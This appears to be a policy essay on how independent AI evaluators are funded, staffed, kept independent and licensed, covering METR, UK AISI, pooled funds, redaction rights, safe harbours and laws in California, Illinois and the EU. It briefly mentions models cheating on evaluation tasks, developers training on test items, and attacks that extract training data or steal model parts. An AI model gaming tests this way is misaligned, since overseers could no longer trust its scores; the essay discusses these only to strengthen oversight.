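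A specialist team can use ready-made tools for part of an evaluation but has to build the rest, as with MirrorCode. Epoch AI built its agent on a standard one from Inspect and runs it in Docker containers (isolated software environments) with no internet access. It had to choose the 25 programs itself, write hundreds or thousands of checks for each, and prevent cheating. It scores the finished code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so a model can't pass by secretly calling that program.

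Each new model still requires work that no framework automates. METR first sets up access, which for an unreleased model means building access controls and working out how the interface behaves. It then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Next, it launches the roughly 1,000 runs that count. In theory these take a day, but METR has to restart when the infrastructure breaks or a task proves faulty. METR then checks the runs for cheating, using both software and manual review, and several reviewers settle disputed scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

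Evaluators can do some of this work before the testing window opens. UK AISI has described writing, reviewing and approving its experiments, and drafting the report, before it connects to the model, leaving only the final prompts and settings for later. Planning in advance also makes it harder for a team to change its question after seeing the results.

Test tasks become less useful as models improve. Early in 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said its newly enlarged suite was already nearly saturated, meaning the best models solved almost everything in it. A randomised trial of how much AI speeds up programmers had also become unreliable, partly because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. An evaluator that budgets for a test suite once, and then only for running it, will within a year or so be paying for scores that no longer distinguish one frontier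 model from another.

Some spending is duplicated. Hugging Face complains that a developer, a university and an auditor may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, then publish a single percentage that nobody else can build on. It promotes a common format for results, Every Eval Ever, and Inspect's logs can be converted to it. Sharing full records is a sensible condition for public funding, with exceptions for hazardous transcripts and for private tasks, which developers could train on if they were published.

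### The people evaluators need

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the skills an evaluation team needs, including designing experiments, adversarial testing, data analysis, interviewing, knowledge of the field where people use the AI, and explaining results to those who must act on them. Few people have more than two or three of these skills. The list leaves out the engineers who keep a thousand runs going, though they are probably the staff a small team will miss first.

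Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and say it overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. People in the two groups often know each other and think alike about risk. Evaluators hired from developers know how the models work, but they may also share the developers' blind spots. No institution yet certifies evaluators, so whoever commissions an evaluation has to judge candidates by their past work.

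Pay makes recruitment harder, particularly for governments. In 2025 Britain's institute advertised most technical posts at between about £65,000 and £145,000 a year, unusually high for the civil service. Anthropic commonly advertised research jobs with salaries starting above $300,000, not counting any shares. A public body is unlikely to outbid companies on salary, but it can offer access to secret information, influence over policy and work that a company would not fund. Bodies bound to ordinary public pay scales, such as the EU's AI Office, have less room to compete.

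Subject experts don't need to be permanent staff, but good ones charge high hourly rates. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills relevant to weapons, paid biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience $200 for each task they finished within five hours. Someone who took the full five hours would earn $40 an hour, and a fixed fee may not persuade a leading virologist to spend that long on a difficult problem.

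Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, found that professionals doing AI training and evaluation work earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and 35 to 50% more for the hardest and scarcest work. Their data come from micro1, which supplies such workers and benefits if clients think they are scarce. Their explanation is still plausible: as models improve, only very hard questions can distinguish between them, and few people can write those. Even ten thousand ordinary annotators would mostly write questions that every frontier model can answer.

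Writing good tasks takes many people, even when each does a little. *APEX-Agents* (2026) used 256 professionals, including former consultants, bankers and lawyers, to write and check 480 office tasks. Experts who had not seen the tasks then did 96 of them from scratch. Of those, about one in ten had a minor fault. The tasks took the experts 1.37 hours on average, while the task writers had estimated 1.70. Without this check, the overestimates would have made models look more capable than they were.

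Automatic graders save the most money when there is a large volume to grade. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) put the cost of judging 10,000 translated passages at about $48,920 for one pass by professional experts and about $1,720 for an automatic system. An automatic grader can replace the experts only if its scores agree with theirs, so it makes sense to use the method UK AISI describes, in which experts write the marking scheme and score a sample, and the evaluator adjusts the grader until it matches them.

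### Where the computing can come from

The developer is the easiest source of support. Free tokens, such as those METR receives, remove most of the cost of running attempts on a closed model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classes such credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them, but treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts. Many of the African projects in the study relied on resources that others controlled. Regardless of who should ultimately pay, an evaluator that accepts credits should keep enough cash to finish a study without them.

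When evaluators use free tokens, the developer's servers also record every question. UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its queries, since a company that sees the test can train its model for it. Developers can log paid queries too, so the contract has to forbid logging.

Cloud computing grants are well suited to running test environments and open-weight models. Google and Microsoft both offer them through academic programmes, according to Adan and colleagues. But Google develops frontier models and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so an evaluator that accepts a grant may still depend on a company with a stake in the models it tests. The grants also tend to be short, which is awkward for a team that has to repeat its tests on every release.

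Public research computers avoid that conflict. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot has offered researchers time on federal machines and resources contributed by companies. Britain's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol, and in 2023 the government promised its new institute priority access. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU and participating states, awards time on supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany. The EU's AI Factories, centres built around such machines, provide computing and advice mainly to start-ups and smaller companies, though researchers can benefit too.

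A European university or small company that evaluates AI can therefore apply, but it will probably have to present its work as research or innovation, because the schemes were designed for those purposes. Research schemes usually expect users to publish their results, so a team evaluating biological weapons risks would need to agree on exceptions first.

The supercomputers are suited to hosting a large open-weight model, fine-tuning it to see what a malicious user could bring out, studying its internals, and grading transcripts in bulk with an open model. They can't run GPT-6 Astra or Claude, because the developers don't release the weights. They are also poorly suited to querying those models, because supercomputers generally run jobs from a queue and many restrict internet connections from the machines that do the computing. Most also forbid Docker for security reasons, so a team that uses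 Inspect with Docker would have to adapt its environments or keep them on rented servers.

Applying for a public compute allocation may not be worth the effort for a modest project. At the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes for an H100, a leading AI chip, 1,000 hours cost $2,500, less than a week of one expert's time. Running 64 H100s all year would cost about $1.4 million, and a public allocation of that size could free enough money to hire several more staff. It has to be a standing allocation, because an evaluator that gets ten business days with a model can't wait for a committee to approve its computer time.

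## Paying evaluators and protecting what they publish

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on that developer for computing, access to future models and perhaps its staff's next jobs. NPR reports that METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. This incentive exists even if no company makes a threat, because METR wants to test each company's next model and the company decides whether it can.

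The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how depending on developers for access can affect a report. METR took no money from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, though they stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They were honest to disclose this, but an investigator with a legal right of entry might have written a harsher report.

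Needing repeat access also makes it hard for evaluators to refuse bad terms. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio went ahead with a narrower evaluation.

Evaluators may also have personal ties to developers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that evaluators who used to work for a developer may still hold shares they cannot yet sell, and that others may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Friendships and shared beliefs are harder to regulate, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that they could produce an ideological "monoculture".

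### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main pressure on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, as client | Money grows with demand and can cover market salaries | To win the next contract |
| Philanthropists | The evaluator can choose its own questions | To suit donors, who may own shares in AI companies |
| The government | Can support unprofitable work for years | Politics, pay limits and a wish to see national companies succeed |
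| A pooled fund | Developers pay, but someone else chooses the evaluator | To please whoever controls the fund and its renewal |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) makes the best case for treating the developer as a client. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and Apollo generally asks for the market rate. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

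These rules cover only the current contract, so a developer can pay in full for an unwelcome report and then hire someone else for the next evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with how banks chose credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk.

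An evaluator's conflict of interest is worse when it does other business with the same client. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, and NPR reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt its AI tools. Neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want the same for AI, so that nobody could evaluate a company and also sell it advice or repairs.

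Anthropic thinks that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Some public money already reaches private evaluators. METR lists UK AISI among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the EU's AI Office. Epoch AI's *Support us* says the organisation is funded mostly by grants and donations but also has contracts with government agencies and large AI companies, including Google. Mixed funding makes it easier for an evaluator to survive the loss of one funder, but readers then need to know which funder has an interest in which result.

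### Where METR and AVERI get their money

METR's first large institutional grant came in 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts the funding for Canary, a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND, at about $38 million, of which about $17 million was for METR. The *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimates that each of METR's three main workstreams could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether.

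In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months for work including risk assessments, incident investigations and evaluations of monitoring systems. CNBC compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, but donors may pay the $71 million over several years, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the growth. The commitments are still large enough for METR to turn down work on bad terms without worrying about next month's salaries.

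METR needs so much money partly because of salaries. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limits recruitment because pay at AI companies has risen so steeply.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is much smaller. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a non-profit think tank trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. According to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, by its launch in January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to pay for 14 staff for two years. The target works out at about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. The money already raised would have supported the full team for about 14 months.

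AVERI accepts free model credits from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Its donors include Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private evaluators, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. Both have an interest in making auditing more common. Their money is less worrying than a developer's would be, but it is a reason to be careful with AVERI's claims about how much auditing the world needs.

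Philanthropy isn't entirely free of the industry's money either. METR's *Why donate?* bans gifts from frontier companies' employees, but the ban doesn't mention investors. In September 2026 a Substack author, Kevin Bass, alleged that support for METR traced back to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not check the allegation. It named two funders, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Neither is on METR's published list of donors, but the list is not exhaustive. Moskovitz has said that the foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, which is one of AVERI's donors, wrote that the organisation did not receive the shares.

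None of this is evidence that a donor influenced a finding. But evaluators could settle such disputes more quickly by publishing each large donor's name, the amount given, the years the donation covers and any significant holding the donor has in a company under review.

### How a pooled fund would work

In a pooled fund, developers pay for evaluation but do not hire the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a fairly simple version in July 2025, and Kalkar and colleagues published a more detailed one in November 2026.

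Koivula and Tlaie would ask leading AI companies to contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion a year would pay about $10 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. Five companies in that range would together contribute between about $50 million and $250 million a year, and the amount would rise as the industry grew. However, a developer that rents its computing reports much less capital spending than one that builds its own data centres, so the fund would have to count rent as well.

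Kalkar and colleagues would charge by workload instead. The fee would reflect the model family, how much the model had changed, the access the evaluator needed and the complexity of the job, with a sliding scale for smaller firms. This matches the fee to the cost of the evaluation, but it gives a company a reason to describe a major update as a minor one. A levy on spending avoids that problem and seems a better way to charge frontier developers.

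The more important difference is whether companies have to pay. Koivula and Tlaie would start with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members could expand their existing AI Safety Fund. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that requires companies to pay in advance and lets the fund enforce payment. They point to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Board's first six years, and ending a member's contract requires the trustees' consent. The consent rule protects individual members well, but the Board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

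Some of this pressure remains even when the law requires companies to pay. American drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products, but Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. A permanent levy would better protect a fund for AI evaluation.

Someone then has to choose the evaluators. The AI Safety Fund, which supports research into test methods, is a partial precedent. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* explains that the non-profit Meridian Institute would run the fund with advice from a committee that included experts from AI companies. That arrangement may be fine for research grants, but for judging the companies' own products, Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give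 technical advice but not vote.

In this design, qualified evaluators bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need. An independent committee with fixed terms rejects bids that are technically weak or insecure before comparing prices. If several bidders qualify, the committee rotates the work or chooses competitively. A company can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot pick a replacement.

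The fund pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence in a form that others can inspect. It doesn't pay more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures, since paying for failures would reward evaluators for exaggerating.

Part of the money goes into a protected reserve for repeating doubtful tests, retesting after a fix and responding to incidents. Documented signs of risk or gaps in the evidence trigger its release, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto its use. The Hugging Face investigation is a good example of the need for a reserve, since no one could have planned for it in an annual budget. The reserve would have paid the investigators, but they would still have needed a legal right of access to investigate inside OpenAI.

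Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months, so a new funding competition for each model would be too slow. A workable fund would choose several evaluation teams in advance, for a year or two at a time, and assign one as soon as a model was ready.

### Who controls the text

Trade secrets and hazardous details give developers legitimate reasons to keep some findings private. The dispute is over who decides.

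If a developer must approve a report before publication, it can block the whole report. Even if it never does, having that power can influence what the evaluator writes. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' publications on 5 October 2026, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it keeps approval rights over new evaluators' reports while the two sides get used to each other. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text and normally redacts confidential information.

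A right to redact is better, but how the contract defines "confidential" matters more than what the right is called. If everything non-public counts as confidential, the developer can remove any finding that required inside access, and the evaluator controls only what outsiders could have found. A narrow clause would list the protected categories, set a deadline, require a visible mark wherever the company removes something, and send disputes to a neutral person. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority with binding powers over access disputes, which could reasonably handle disputes about redactions too.

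A right of reply lets the company correct errors without controlling the report. The company should publish its reply next to the evaluator's text rather than edit the draft, because readers cannot see edits to a draft. METR handled this well in May 2026, when Anthropic planned changes to its report on automated research. METR published its original review alongside the updated one, explained the differences in an appendix, and recommended that readers use the original.

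Kalkar and colleagues would also write different reports for different readers:

| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The company and the body that oversees evaluators | The full report and evidence |
| A regulator or court, if the company must correct something | The same full record, under the same security rules |
| People resolving a dispute | The parts that bear on it |
| A business that uses the model | Findings about its own use, without the developer's secrets |
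| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns from many evaluations |
| The public | What the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits |

Publishing only a short statement could work where a regulator reads the full report and can act on it. Without such a regulator, the public needs much more. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and for other evaluators to repeat it where feasible. Whoever commissions an evaluation should start from that default and make the company justify each exception.

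### When the evidence is too thin to judge

If an evaluator can report only "pass" or "fail", a developer benefits from withholding evidence. The evaluator sees too little to find any danger, and the lack of a finding looks like a pass. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence to count as a valid result. The evaluator's report should separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess.

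The Hugging Face investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they might have had to answer some of their questions with "not enough evidence." In May, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, but it did not find that the risk was high, so a forced choice between "safe" and "dangerous" would have misled readers.

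A company might prefer a finding of "insufficient evidence" to "fail", and if customers and regulators treat that finding as harmless, the company will still benefit from withholding information. They should instead treat the claim as unproven and delay any approval that depends on it. The evaluator should receive its full fee, since otherwise it would have a reason to reach a verdict it could not support.

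Evaluators could also use this finding to avoid offending anyone. To prevent that, the report should list what the evaluator asked for, when it asked, what it received and which question the missing material would have answered. A plan recorded before testing starts makes such a list hard to invent afterwards. The report should also state whether evidence is missing because the company withheld it or because nobody yet has a reliable method, since more access would solve only the first problem.

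### Researchers whom nobody invited

These arrangements cover only evaluators with a contract. Many outsiders open an account and start testing without one, and they can investigate problems that neither the company nor a fund thought to pay for. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that stole parts of a working commercial model. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports broad agreement among the workshop's speakers that outside evaluators need more legal and technical protection.

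Automated abuse filters can mistake this kind of research for an attack. Companies' terms of service often forbid it, and a company that detects it can close the researcher's account. In March 2024 more than 100 experts signed an open letter about the problem, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). The journalist Lucas Mearian reported that researchers complained some companies had already suspended accounts or changed their terms to deter certain evaluations. Researchers also feared legal action, and a suspended researcher might have no way to appeal. A ban in the middle of a study can destroy months of work, so some people will avoid the subject.

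A safe harbour would address both fears. The legal part is a company's promise not to sue anyone who tests in good faith, follows published rules and reports dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. The technical part is a promise not to suspend a researcher's account for such work, or to restore it after a prompt appeal to someone outside the team that suspended it. Neither part should protect anyone who steals customers' data or publishes instructions for a weapon. A company's promise cannot bind prosecutors or other companies, so full protection would need a change in the law.

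Companies' early offers were uneven. After seeing a draft of the researchers' proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing if researchers disclosed vulnerabilities properly, but made no explicit legal promise. Companies can change these terms at any time, so researchers should read the current version and keep a dated copy. They should also get written permission for anything a filter might wrongly flag as an attack.

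Developers' newer offers mostly go to people they have chosen. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of how people use Claude, through a tool that protects users' privacy. Such studies are valuable, particularly for everyday harms, which task suites miss, but the pilot does not help researchers whom Anthropic did not select. In a letter signed in September 2026, more than 200 researchers asked for protection from retaliation, among other conditions for independent evaluation.

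### Would strict rules exclude the experts?

Few people know frontier models well, and many of them have worked for a developer, own shares in one or live with someone who does. Rules that excluded them all could leave evaluation to people who have no conflicts of interest but don't know where to look for problems.

This objection is much stronger against strict rules about people than against pooled funds. A fund could hire METR, Apollo or SecureBio to do the work they do now, with the same staff. The developer would no longer choose among them, but that seems unlikely to make the tests less expert. A committee might choose badly, so a company that knows a bidder lacks an essential skill should be able to object, with evidence, before the work starts.

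Conflict-of-interest rules for individual evaluators need more care. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in it. A former OpenAI engineer with unsold shares could still evaluate Anthropic, though critics might reasonably question their neutrality because they have a stake in a rival. If that engineer is the only person who understands some part of OpenAI's systems, the team evaluating OpenAI could take written advice from them, publish the conflict and leave the conclusions to others. If no single evaluator has all the necessary skills, Kalkar and colleagues would allow a group to work together, or hire specialists, with one organisation accountable for the result.

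The drawback of rotation is that a new team needs time to learn a company's systems. Replacing part of the team each year would preserve more knowledge than replacing everyone at once. A ban on later employment may lead people to refuse evaluation jobs, because it would bar them from the best-paying employers in their field. A pooled fund could pay evaluators for a waiting period of perhaps six months before they join a company they have assessed. A small non-profit would struggle to pay for this itself.

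One proposal from the companies' side would further shrink the pool of evaluators. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion to protect trade secrets included barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The concern about leaks is reasonable, but if the ban covered whole organisations, each one would depend on a single company for access. A ban on individuals would provide most of the protection, and an organisation like METR could still have teams at several companies and compare what they found.

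## Qualifying and licensing evaluators

Whoever runs a fund that assigns evaluators, or enforces a law that requires developers to hire them, must decide who is fit to do the work before the methods have settled. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AI evaluators have no established curricula, proficiency tests, credentials or professional codes, and there is no accepted process for checking that their methods work. An authority that licensed evaluators today would mostly be judging CVs and paperwork.

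Evaluators of AI systems are also hard to examine. Fathom, the campaign group that sponsored California's new law on evaluators, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the same input can produce different outputs, by chance or because the model or its settings changed. If two evaluators disagree, one may be incompetent, or both may be right but have tested slightly different systems.

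### What AEF-1 asks of an evaluation

AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, is the closest thing the field has to a shared set of minimum conditions. According to Adan and colleagues, the conditions cover access, computing, time, autonomy and openness about methods.

The evaluator must at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and should ideally see its internals. Query access alone is a low minimum, because black-box testing can miss a lot. The evaluator also needs enough compute for iterative and exploratory testing. If it only has enough to run an agreed list of tests once, it cannot follow up on strange results.

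Evaluators must have enough time for a thorough assessment. AEF-1 treats 20 business days as a common need, but developers have often given much less.

Analytic autonomy means that the evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results. OpenAI's right to approve METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to reconcile with this. Evaluators must also be open about their methods, so that readers can judge the work. Kalkar and colleagues recommend barring evaluators who own shares in the company, a rule that also comes from AEF-1.

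AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. A team could meet its conditions in one evaluation and miss them in the next because the developer allowed only four days, so an authority that used AEF-1 to decide who qualifies would penalize evaluators for limits that developers set. Adan and colleagues add that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator has sufficient access and doesn't cover whether the evaluator could get that access on its own terms and keep it. AEF-1 would work better as a label on each report stating which conditions were met, and authorities would need to test evaluators' competence separately.

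### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The European Union needs such a test soon, because its rules give external evaluators a role in assessing the most capable models. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those models, wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to apply by 21 June for a workshop on the requirements. Applicants needed experience with high-quality evaluations, a strong record of writing on AI governance, or both. The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 took part on 15 July.

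The Office published its report on 21 October. The summary in European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* divides the criteria as follows:

- **Qualification:** the evaluator needs expertise in the relevant field, such as biology or computer security, and the skills to evaluate systemic risks.
- **Independence:** the evaluator must be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

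Participants mostly liked the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in the report, which it describes as its current view and may revise.

Financial independence needed clarifying. An evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a provider depends on it less than one that gets 60%, but any cutoff between them will be arbitrary. The provider might also supply free computing, which doesn't appear as income.

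Scoring evaluators on each criterion can show where they are weak, unlike a simple pass or fail, but combining the scores can hide those weaknesses. An evaluator that scores nine out of ten for expertise and three for independence has the same average as one that scores six for each, but a provider could pressure the first much more easily. A sound system would set a minimum score for each criterion and publish the scores separately.

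The Office should also be careful about whose advice it takes. Organisations with a record of evaluating frontier models were natural choices for the workshop, but some of them will presumably want good scores themselves, and established evaluators benefit from criteria that reward a long track record.

The proposal covers evaluators that providers engage. The call for participants excluded the AI Act's scientific panel and the experts the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations, so a good score would not by itself qualify anyone for those roles.

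### Designation without a duty, and a duty without designation

American lawmakers moved faster in 2026, but most of their laws provided for either approving evaluators or requiring their use, not both. Some let a state approve evaluators but don't require anyone to use them. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors, but no public body approves the auditors first.

| Measure | Status | Who approves evaluators | Who must undergo evaluation |
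|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law; rules due by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register by 2029 | State registry | Nobody; the duty falls on auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five bodies | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year |
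| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | Department of Commerce | Very large frontier developers, every six months |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft | CAISI | Developers of frontier models, twice a year |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates the status of "independent verification organization" (IVO) for evaluators that the state judges to have shown expertise. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider their technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest and whether they are independent of the party they assess. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from that party, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

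Under the law's express terms, no developer has to engage an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The main benefit to a developer is modest. If someone sues over harm from its AI, an audit that followed one of the law's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version offered much more. Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to rebut that presumption. Dropping the presumption was probably wise, because keeping it would have made a lenient certificate very valuable before anyone knew how to tell a lenient certifier from a strict one.

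The agency will have to clarify who qualifies as an IVO, because SB 813 is unclear. The bill defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law, but a later clause allows an IVO to register without doing such audits. A laboratory that only tests models for biological risks therefore can't be sure whether it qualifies. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, was clearer because it also counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

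The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Their knowledge will be useful, but they should advise without voting because they will be helping to write the criteria for the evaluators who judge their employers.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed at the same time, creates a registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Designation under SB 813, rather than registration, is meant to show customers technical skill.

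**Connecticut and other states.** Connecticut's pilot, part of a law passed in May, lets the state choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Companies that pass can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. The cap makes the pilot easy to supervise, but any other qualified applicants would have to wait. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would have the attorney general issue voluntary licences.

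Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins explain that California's and New York's earlier frontier AI laws only require large developers to describe how they use third parties.

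The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, unredacted, but can require that it be read on site and can restrict note-taking.

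Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, and the copy it sends to the state is also redacted. This is a weakness because the officials who enforce the law may not see the passages that would give them reason to act.

The audit is also narrow. It assesses the organisation, checking whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, chiefly that it write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor also examines the company's internal controls but doesn't have to test a model, and the law provides no substitute for dangerous-capability tests. A developer that faithfully followed a weak plan could get a good report.

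MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the field has about a year and a half to build the expertise the Illinois law will need. California's criteria may come too late to help with the first Illinois audits, since SB 813's deadline for publishing them is 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins. Until then, the developer chooses its auditor, and the auditor's competence may become an issue only if the attorney general questions it afterwards. Illinois could later treat designation in California as evidence of competence, without requiring it.

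The two federal proposals would license evaluators and require developers to use them. The FRONTIER AI Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require very large developers to undergo assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have CAISI license the IVOs. Neither is binding; in October, Kalkar and colleagues listed the first as an introduced bill and the second as a discussion draft.

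The discussion draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. A small evaluator might need this protection, because a single suit from a frontier developer could ruin it. But the draft would also protect a careless evaluator, so the main check on sloppy work would be the threat of losing its licence. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Illinois has prepared for possible federal rules by letting developers comply through a federal law instead, provided that law requires equivalent audits.

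### Three imagined applicants

Suppose three organisations want to evaluate the same developer. The first is an experienced non-profit that runs its tests on free credits from the developer. The second is a large consultancy that also sells AI services to the developer. The third is a new university team with good researchers, no ties to the industry and no completed evaluations.

| Test | Non-profit on credits | Consultancy | University team |
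|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Can meet it, one evaluation at a time | Can meet it if the contract leaves analysis and presentation to the consultancy | Can meet it if the developer gives enough access and time |
| AI Office's proposed criteria | Strong on skill, doubtful on operational influence | Weak on financial influence | Strong on independence, unproven on skill |
| California SB 813 | May depend on the developer operationally | Must show that other business doesn't affect its judgment | Must persuade the agency that its staff and methods are good enough |
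| Illinois SB 315 | Probably eligible | Doubtful | Doubtful until it has experience |

The non-profit resembles METR, which also gets tokens from AI companies. One test in SB 813 is whether an evaluator has any "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses. A non-profit that would have to stop work if the credits ended seems to be dependent in this way. But SB 813 also lets an evaluator accept a market-rate fee, so a contractor that charged the developer and then bought tokens with the money might pass this test more easily, which would be an odd result. The agency could avoid it by asking whether the applicant could finish its current study if the developer withdrew all support, and designating the non-profit once it had the cash reserves to do so.

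Whether the consultancy may audit its client depends on what counts as a financial interest, which the Illinois law does not define. Shares clearly count, and the audit fee clearly doesn't, because the law permits it. A separate $20 million consulting contract is less clear, and a lawyer for the consultancy would argue that only ownership counts. Kalkar and colleagues want to ban evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, which would settle the matter and is the better rule. The consultancy could still hold a licence and evaluate developers that aren't its clients.

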